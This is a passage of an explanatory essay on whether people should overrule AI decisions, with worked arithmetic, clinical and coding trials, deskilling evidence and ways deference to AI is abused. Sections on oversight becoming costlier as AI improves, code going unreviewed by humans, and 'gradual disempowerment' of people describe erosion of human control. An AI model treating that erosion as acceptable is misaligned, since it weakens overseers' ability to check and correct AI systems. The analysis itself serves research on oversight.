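The left side counts the AI errors that the officer corrects, and the right side counts the correct AI answers that she overrules. If she keeps her answer in 80% of the cases where she is right and the AI is wrong, she corrects 48 errors. To do better than the AI alone, she must then accept its answer in more than 70% of the cases where it is right and she is wrong. Even if she never gives up a right answer, she must accept more than 62.5%. If she judges every disagreement correctly, she gets 960 cases right.

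Beating her own unaided score is much easier. An officer who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin gets 740 + 30 + 80 = 850 cases right. More generally, one who accepts a fixed share *a* of the advice, regardless of whether it is right, gets 800 + 100*a* right. Accepting any of the advice improves on working alone, but the total never exceeds the AI's 900. A gain over the unaided person is therefore no evidence that the person has added any judgment.

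The doctors in the dermatology experiment did add some, with an *s* of 65% and an *r* of 64%. At those rates, the benefits officer would get about 882 cases right, 82 more than she gets alone and 18 fewer than the AI. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose an index that subtracts the better partner's result from the pair's, then divides by the better partner's. The better partner here is the AI, so the index is (882 − 900)/900, or −2%.

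The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose a new version gets 980 cases right, so that only the officer is right in 10 cases and only the AI is right in 190. Even if the officer corrects the AI in all 10 cases, she must accept about 95% of the AI's corrections to do as well as the AI alone.

### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To put different kinds of score on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The gain over people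 alone may be overestimated, because there were signs that journals had favoured studies reporting such gains. There were no signs of similar bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, pairs did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (*g* = 0.19), but this could be chance, since there were only 34 results. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, both partners produced a complete answer and the person chose between them.

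Which partner was stronger mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, pairs did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, pairs did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%.

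Vaccaro and her co-authors think that people who are better at a task may also be better at knowing when to trust the AI. The benefits office example suggests another explanation, which doesn't require any difference in judgment. Suppose that when the officer and the AI disagree, she keeps 90% of her right answers but corrects only half of her wrong ones. Together they get 740 + 54 + 80 = 874 cases right, fewer than the AI alone. If the officer were instead the one who got 900 right alone and the AI got 800, the same two rates would give 740 + 144 + 30 = 914, more than either alone. Her habit of sticking to her own answer causes fewer errors when she is right more often than the AI.

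The experiments varied so much that their average predicts little about any particular office. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, also notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the systems tested were not generative AI, and all the studies predate current models.

### Trials with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been included before. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). The second comparison requires a measurement of the AI alone, which was available for only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments.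 The exact figures are provisional because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. The overall pattern is more credible than the figures because it matches an analysis that people carried out on different studies.

Randomised trials of doctors show where the loss arises. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment of a case with theirs and listed the points of disagreement. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, 53 of whom saw suggestions from GPT-5 after answering alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic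 Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a tool that listened to 13 Spanish family doctors as they questioned simulated patients. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

The table adds the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues. The trials measured different things, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Trial | Measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
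|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Median score for diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who answered first | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among up to three | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among up to three | 65% | 75% | No significant difference from the doctors |

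None of these trials found that doctors with AI clearly beat the AI alone. In the kidney trial, the doctors lost the most accuracy by rejecting good advice. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases, so *r* was 48%. They changed only one of their 69 right first answers to a wrong one after seeing a wrong suggestion. Those 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with them, so *s* is uncertain. This makes little difference, because with *r* at 48% the benefits office would get only about 876 cases right even if *s* were 100%.

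Everett and colleagues found a much smaller gap, which was not statistically significant. Setting out the disagreements may have helped the doctors use the advice. However, the score for the AI alone rests on 30 responses, so a moderate gap could still exist. The study's figure for doctors without AI comes from the first answers of doctors who knew they would see advice later, which may understate how well doctors do without it. In the kidney trial, doctors who were about to see GPT-5's suggestions got 25% of cases right at first, compared with 37% in the separate group without AI. They may have tried less hard because help was coming, or the difference may be chance. AI advice added 32 percentage points compared with their own first answers, but only 20 compared with the separate group.

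Advice may even do harm when people don't need it. In the Spanish trial, doctors did about 8 points worse with the tool on the easiest quarter of cases, though they did 44 points better on the hardest. Some of this is probably an artefact of how Cusacovich and colleagues sorted the cases. They defined a case as easy if the unaided doctors usually got it right, so a case on which those doctors were lucky would count as easy, and the doctors with AI would seem to do worse on it.

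Beginners can gain a great deal from AI advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. This is augmentation, meaning that people did better with AI than without it, but it doesn't show that the students did better than the model would have alone.

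AI advice may also help less in a clinic than on written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few treatments failed even without the model, so it had little room to improve the result.

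Records from ordinary practice can't show whether people with AI advice decide better than people or AI alone, either. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. They had seen the list before choosing, so their agreement doesn't show that the list was right.

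### The accuracy cost of human override

When the AI is more accurate than the person, giving the person the final decision in every case can make decisions less accurate. At the dermatology doctors' rates, the benefits office would make 18 more mistakes per 1,000 cases than if it let the AI decide. The office may have other reasons to accept the extra mistakes, such as accountability, but it can't justify the officer's veto by claiming that it reduces mistakes overall.

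AI doesn't always make better decisions than people. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models outperformed people in 33% of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. According to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, an earlier meta-analysis of 83 studies found that AI models performed about as well as non-expert doctors and almost 16 percentage points worse than experts. Many of these studies tested models weaker than today's, so an office needs to test both its staff and its current software on its own cases before it decides which should make the final decision.

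The experiments also test the last step of a decision more than the rest of the main role. The researchers chose the question, and usually the facts, before anyone took part. Participants then answered the same question as the AI and decided whether to change their minds. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

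The 2026 update found that people and AI together did better when they divided the work, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dividing the work may not have caused the better results, because the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding fits the earlier point that a person usually improves on a more accurate AI only by adding information it lacks.

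An officer can also improve the results by overruling the AI less often. The reviewers in the earlier example who raised the office's total to 914 had an *s* of only 50% but an *r* of 90%. An officer with the dermatology doctors' rates would correct more of the AI's errors but get only 882 cases right. If the AI is usually right, a person who overrules it rarely and with good evidence is more useful than one who resists bad advice more often but also rejects much more good advice.

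### What average accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human override can reply that an AI that makes fewer errors may still do more harm if its errors are severe. An officer who corrects and introduces errors at the same rates as the dermatology doctors would correct about 39 of the AI's errors and introduce about 57 of her own. Her changes reduce total harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, at least one and a half times as harmful as those she introduces.

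Vaccaro and colleagues accept this reasoning for areas such as radiology and bail, where a rare mistake can do extreme harm. But many of the experiments they pooled used a single measure of accuracy, and they didn't test whether people are especially good at catching the worst errors. People can also introduce severe errors, for example by overruling a correct decision to pay a family that is about to lose its home.

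Another reply is that when many offices use the same software, they all share its mistakes. If it mishandles applicants with two employers, it will mishandle them in every town. A hundred officers working alone would make more mistakes in total, but some would treat these applicants correctly, and the contrast between offices might expose the problem. This is a sound reason to care about more than the error rate, though none of the trials above measured how one system's mistakes add up across many institutions.

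It also assumes that people's errors differ from the AI's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgments may coincide because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. The Spanish trial offers limited evidence of this. The tool's main suggestion was wrong in 47 consultations where the doctors couldn't see its advice, and the doctors made the same mistake in 19 of them. The tool worked only from the conversation, so if a doctor forgot to ask about a symptom, neither had the information.

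A case unlike those on which developers trained and tested an AI doesn't by itself give a person an advantage over it, though one might expect it to. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, who gave people and AI unfamiliar kinds of cases in three difficult tasks and found that people working with the AI did not beat the AI alone.

Better evidence supports a related point, that AI's results on prepared cases exaggerate what it can do alone. Goh and colleagues caution that clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case before the model saw them, and that their trial didn't test skills such as interviewing patients. They therefore reject the conclusion that a model should diagnose patients without a doctor's oversight. The 2026 review also found that models beat people less often on realistic tasks. This evidence supports having people gather and check the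 facts, but it doesn't show that they should overrule the AI after doing so.

AI advice can help even when a question has no single correct answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 doctors answered questions of this kind about how to manage patients after a diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, using a scoring guide that experts had agreed on over several rounds of consultation.

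But the trial could score the answers only because the experts had agreed on what made one answer better than another. People may never agree on how many wrongful payments an office should tolerate to prevent one family from being wrongly refused. Without that agreement, nobody can say that the AI is right in 900 cases or calculate *s* and *r*. No accuracy trial can show who should settle such a question, so the case for human control here rests on the argument that people are entitled to set their own aims.

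## How repeated use turns into dependence

People can lose the ability to act on their own aims even if they keep the right to set them. The experiments described so far were too short to show what happens to an office that uses AI every day for years. Over that time, its staff, workload and training adapt to the software.

Dependence can develop without anyone choosing it. Benefits officers may accept AI recommendations because checking takes longer, and check even less after months of good advice. Their managers see files moving faster and raise the quota. Officers who rarely judge a file by themselves get worse at it, and recruits never learn. Eventually the office gives up the staff and procedures it would need to work without the software. Each step can be sensible by itself, but nobody asks whether the office should still rely on the AI so much. This inertia becomes dependence once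 the office can no longer manage without the AI.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts nobody knows how to automate. Operators also have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. That takes skill, which they can keep only by doing the work the machine now does. Bainbridge thought the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

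Bainbridge didn't measure how quickly skills fade. Recent studies of AI provide some figures, though the evidence is much better for some steps toward dependence than for others.

### Checking less

An officer can accept a recommendation with one click, but checking it takes her 15 minutes, and overruling it may also require a written explanation. People can strongly prefer the easier course. In the first pilot study for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the comparison group, who had been told to write code without AI, used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. These were online workers doing a one-off task, so they had less reason to obey than an employee would.

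Good advice then makes checking seem pointless. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In a 2026 summary of his research, Spatola wrote that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect, but it supports the earlier suspicion that people become less alert once a system is usually right.

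In a field experiment described by the HBS AI Institute, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how people's attention changes as AI gets better. Recruiters who had the more accurate of two AI systems put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than those with the weaker system.

The researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more it costs to motivate people to oversee it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. For example, suppose an officer considers the effort of reading a file properly to be worth $3, and her office pays her for every AI error she catches. If she can catch 60 errors per 1,000 files, reading them all is worth her while only if she earns more than $50 per catch. If a better AI leaves only 10 such errors per 1,000 files, the payment has to exceed $300. If it leaves one in 10,000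 files, the payment has to exceed $30,000.

Officers also check files out of conscience, of course. But a conscientious officer still needs enough time, and the next step takes it away.

### Caseloads that grow faster than review

The best figures on workload come from software development. Developers submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

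| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and handled the increase by approving roughly twice as many as before without comment.

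The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company produced before, about 11 received no human review. It later produced about 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those received none. The number of changes without human review therefore rose roughly ninefold.

Lighter review did not visibly damage the product. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that many of the old reviews were unnecessary, or that the AI reviewers did the job well. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss some defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, which a count of reversals does not measure.

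This was one company, unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. Still, other research suggests the same pattern. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and people often steered the AI instead of examining its code independently. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers had 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If each proper review takes more work, a reviewer with twice as many changes to read will fall behind even sooner.

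A benefits office can come to depend on AI summaries even if no one tells staff to read less carefully. An officer who reads each file for 15 minutes completes 32 in an eight-hour day. If AI summaries cut this to 5 minutes, she can complete 96, and her manager will probably make that the quota. She then has no spare time for doubtful cases. If she read just ten files in full, she would have less than four minutes for each of the others.

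Spatola argues that such pressure changes people as well as their schedules. As they adapt to highly automated work, he writes, they get worse at resisting conformity and detecting errors, especially when the drawbacks of questioning the system seem to outweigh the benefits.

### Whether experienced people lose their skill

Most of the direct evidence on deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through lack of practice, concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. Software can now mark suspected polyps on the screen.

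Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards the centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

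Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause. But a comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that statistical adjustment probably didn't remove every such difference, and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed per examination, but they are so rare that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

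A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. These differences could easily be due to chance.

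The two results can both be true because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once people work without AI again. Their trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. Its confidence interval allows for a drop of about 5 percentage points in the experienced doctors' rate, nearly as much as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, though the doctors may have been improving for other reasons during that time.

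If the Polish effect is real, a change in how doctors search explains it more plausibly than lost knowledge, because a doctor with 28 years of experience is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Zhou, like Pedersen and colleagues, cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for a marker may keep searching less actively when the software is off. Such a habit could reverse quickly, which would fit the Norwegian result, but until it does, patients are no better off than if the doctor had lost the skill.

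The evidence that experienced people lose skill is suggestive but limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling other than the Polish study.

### Newcomers who never learn

Someone who has used AI from the start may lack the skills that an experienced person can return to. Shen and Tamkin's main experiment provides randomised evidence on this. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

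The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This probably taught them how the library can go wrong, which a person also needs to know to supervise code written by an AI.

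Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how participants used the assistant. Four let it do everything and scored 39% on average. Seven asked it only to explain concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than the four who delegated everything. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the seven may have been more eager to learn. The quiz came right after the task, so it is unknown whether the gap would have lasted through months of work with Trio.

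AI may help newcomers when it directs their attention and leaves the task to them. A trainee doctor who sees software mark a polyp she had missed gets an immediate lesson in what to look for, unlike a programmer who pastes in a finished solution. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with polyp-detection software later performed better colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but the final figure was not significantly different from the first once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

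Even if no experienced officer lost any skill, a benefits office would still change as people left. If 10% of its staff leave each year and recruits replace them, after seven years just over half the officers will never have worked there without the software.

### Why nobody notices

Suppose the officer in the invented benefits office at first judges every disagreement correctly, so the office gets 960 of 1,000 cases right. A few years later she still accepts all 160 of the AI's good corrections but catches only 30 of the 60 errors she used to catch, so the total falls to 740 + 160 + 30 = 930.

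Accuracy has fallen only from 96% to 93%, though she has lost half her ability to catch the AI's errors. A manager who remembers that officers got 80% right before the AI arrived will consider this a success. Even an office that audits its decisions would have to examine about 900 files from before the decline and 900 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standards. At 100 files a month, that would take nine months of audits on each side.

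The officer's own ability could fall much further without affecting the office's results. As long as she accepts the AI's answer whenever it is right, the office gets those 900 cases right. She could once have decided 740 of them correctly alone. If she could now manage only 500, but still corrected 30 of the AI's 100 errors, the office's accuracy would still be 93%. But if the software broke down, she would get 530 of 1,000 cases right (500 + 30) instead of 800.

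Di Santi and Florida propose measuring this loss directly, as the change in a person's score between two tests taken without AI, divided by the time between the tests. If the officer's score fell from 80% to 53% over three years, she would be losing 9 percentage points a year. The researchers tested the measure only in a computer simulation, which provides no evidence about how fast real people decline. But an office has to collect this rate, because data on joint accuracy can't replace it.

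### When going back stops being an option

An organisation can become dependent even if its staff keep all their skills. Suppose the benefits office receives 320 applications a day and once employed ten officers who each read 32. With the AI, each officer has a quota of 96 a day, so four officers are enough and the office doesn't replace the other six when they leave. If the software then fails, the remaining four can read only 128 applications a day, and the backlog grows by 192 a day. After four weeks, 3,840 households are waiting.

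The office may also have lost records and knowledge that are harder to replace than staff. If officers no longer write down their reasons, the files contain only the AI's summaries, and nobody can look up how the office used to handle an unusual case. The manual for processing applications by hand may predate three changes in the law, and the people who could train new officers may have retired. Each loss makes it more expensive to stop using the AI, and this organisational lock-in means the office will put up with worse service or higher prices before it stops.

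Individuals may recover from dependence on AI much faster than organisations. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, a doctor who stops using AI may be back to normal within months. An office that has to find, hire and train six officers could take years, and families need their benefits in the meantime.

Researchers have measured lock-in much less than they have measured individual skill. Data from one company, described by He and colleagues, offer a hint of how it might begin. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. This isn't proof of lock-in, because the company may well have thought the extra work was worth the price. But by the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of its code changes, and no person was reviewing about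 a third of them. A company in that position could not easily return to its old way of working if the price doubled again.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this kind of reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could lose control through many small decisions to let AI do more of the work. This could happen without an AI system seizing power, the scenario that many warnings about AI describe.

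Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions can function without people and have less reason to serve them. People would still be able to vote and choose what they buy, but these powers could also weaken, because influence in one area carries over to others. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to shape the law and public opinion. The researchers conclude that people's loss of influence could become practically irreversible.

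Competition is supposed to explain why people wouldn't stop in time. Suppose two insurers compete, and one keeps staff in the main role while the other lets AI decide. If the second is cheaper and about as accurate, it takes the first one's customers. Each insurer might prefer that both keep staff in the main role, but either would lose business by doing so alone. Countries face the same pressure, particularly in military matters, and so do individual employees. He and colleagues note that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. A benefits office has no competitors, but a finance ministry can compare its cost per case with that of other offices.

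Critics can dispute the premise about competition. Countries already limit harmful competition through rules on working hours or food safety that bind every company at once. A law requiring human review would likewise cost all insurers about the same. This reply is good where one government can set the rules, but weaker where governments compete with each other. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a government that needs its citizens less has less reason to pass such laws.

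Critics also argue that people can keep control without doing the work, as shareholders do in a company that others run. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask them to warn of any loss of influence and help prevent it. But not everyone owns shares, and those who do depend on courts and governments to enforce their claims. People could also see a problem coming and still fail to agree on a solution, as they have with many environmental problems. Even if the owners kept control, they might be a small group with power over everyone else, which would be a serious harm, though not the disempowerment of humanity as a whole.

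The argument also assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all important work. Past automation destroyed some jobs and created others, so employers and governments still needed people. If that continues, the mechanism is much weaker. None of the studies in this section can settle whether it will. The software company's case shows that an organisation can hand over much of its checking within about a year, but it provides no evidence for the much larger claim that societies will stop serving people who no longer do the checking.

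### The calculator objection

Few adults can still do long division quickly, and the loss has done little harm. People who worry about dependence on AI therefore have to explain why it would be different from dependence on calculators.

Losing a skill to a tool is fairly harmless when the tool rarely fails and people can recognise its failures without that skill. A calculator, for example, is almost never wrong. Its user can enter the wrong numbers, but a rough sense of size is usually enough to notice the mistake. An officer multiplying a monthly wage of $1,200 by 12 who types an extra zero will see $144,000, and she doesn't need long division to know that this can't be a benefit applicant's income. She also decides what to calculate and why.

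Adding up payslips passes this test, but noticing that a payslip belongs to somebody else fails it, because officers would need that skill to catch the software's mistakes. The programmers who learned less about faults in code also lacked the skill they would need to check the AI's work.

The objection is stronger when the tool does better than people ever did, because even a real loss of skill can then be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raises the rate by 8.1 points in examinations that use it and lowers it by 6 points in those that don't, a clinic will find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it uses AI in more than about 43% of examinations. If it uses AI in every examination, the loss of unaided skill matters only when the AI misses an adenoma or is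 out of order.

That calculation combines figures from different studies, and the true threshold could be higher. Zhou explains that, according to Budzyń and colleagues, doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have already become worse at working without AI. If so, the trials made AI look more helpful than it is. The answer also depends on where the doctor works next. If she trains in a hospital with the software and moves to a clinic without it, she will still have the loss of skill, but her new patients won't benefit from the software.

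Calculators are cheap, and many companies make them. If a calculator breaks or its supplier raises prices, the user can buy another the same day and get the same answers. A benefits office that has built its records and procedures around one company's AI can't switch so easily.

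## How dependence on AI can be abused

An office that can't manage without its software is exposed to price rises. If its officers also rarely question the software's recommendations, whoever controls the software can change thousands of decisions without persuading a single officer. That is abuse in the everyday sense, but automation researchers also use the word for something that requires no bad intentions.

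### Two meanings of abuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways of dealing with automation. *Use* is an operator's choice to switch it on or off, *misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it. *Abuse* is automating a task without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who have to work with the system. Designers and managers commit abuse, and the operator's job becomes a by-product of whatever they chose to automate.

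In a benefits office, for example, managers might have software read the files and leave officers to approve 96 recommendations a day. Nobody wants the officers to over-rely on the software, but they have little alternative when their job is set up this way.

Abuse can also lead to disuse. Parasuraman and Riley explain that people commonly stop using automation because of false alarms, which designers often cause by forgetting how rare the problem they want to detect is. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent. The software flags 9 of these, but also flags 10% of the 990 honest ones, so only 9 of its 108 flags are correct. An officer who finds nothing wrong with eleven of every twelve flagged files may start ignoring the flags, including the correct ones.

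People abuse dependence on AI when they exploit others' deference to a system to get a result they could not get or justify openly. Careless automation makes this easier, because officers who have no time to check the software can't notice that someone has tampered with it.

### Four ways to exploit deference

The most direct way to abuse dependence on AI is to change the system's defaults. In the earlier example, the threshold for granting a benefit rose from a 20% chance of qualifying to 50% when a wrongful refusal was treated as no worse than a wrongful payment, instead of four times as bad. Someone could make that change in the software's settings. If the office handles 100,000 applications a year and a tenth of them fall between the two thresholds, the software will then recommend refusing 10,000 more households a year. If their average chance of qualifying is 35%, about 3,500 of them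 are entitled to the money. A prejudiced officer reading 32 files a day would need about 14 years to read 100,000 applications.

Such abuse requires access to the settings, officers who usually follow the recommendation, and no outsiders comparing the settings with the law. It can also work through software that makes no recommendation. Ji argues that the way AI systems rank and format options can make some possibilities seem realistic while others go unnoticed.

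Officials can also present a policy choice as a technical result. A minister could announce that new software has found thousands of ineligible households when it has only applied a stricter threshold. This can mislead the public if they can't see the threshold and the people who chose it keep quiet, especially since people tend to regard computers as objective. The Australian Academy of the Humanities warns that "the computer said so" can become an excuse that leaves recipients to prove the computer wrong.

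A third possibility is to let the blame fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technical system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers at first blamed human error. But other people had made the operators' mistakes likely. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and managers had tolerated problems with a clogged pipe for weeks.

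Official rules can have the same effect. Elish explains that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

She also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking down before the crash, so she was partly to blame, but she had no say in how Uber designed the car.

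Blame shifts to a visible person with formal responsibility when less visible people have more control. Timing can also affect who is blamed. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first one, when the manufacturer had already taken the blame, so the technicians were not blamed. Elish notes that a crumple zone can form by accident. It is abuse in the everyday sense only if somebody knowingly sets it up or exploits it.

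The last way takes the least effort. If software makes an old practice easy to continue, the people who benefit from it can leave the software running without having to defend the practice. Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that the computer arrived just in time to save American institutions that might otherwise have had to change radically. He suggested that without computers, for example, officials might have let neighbourhoods run welfare, or replaced much of it with a negative income tax, which pays people on low incomes through the tax system. Instead they built a huge computerised administration, which created an interest in keeping the existing system.

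Weizenbaum himself had helped build such a system in the 1950s, a check-processing computer for the Bank of America. According to *The Limits of Computation*, Americans were writing eight billion checks a year by 1952, and bankers expected 14 billion by 1960. The computer let the bank keep using paper checks. Nobody can know whether banks would otherwise have found something better, and the same uncertainty weakens his claim about welfare. Computers may have removed a pressure to reform, as he argued, but reform might not have happened even without them.

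AI that learns from past decisions could preserve old practices. If officers used to refuse applicants with two employers, a model trained on their files will probably learn to do the same, although nobody wrote such a rule. The practice can survive for years unless someone has a duty to reconsider it.

### Robodebt

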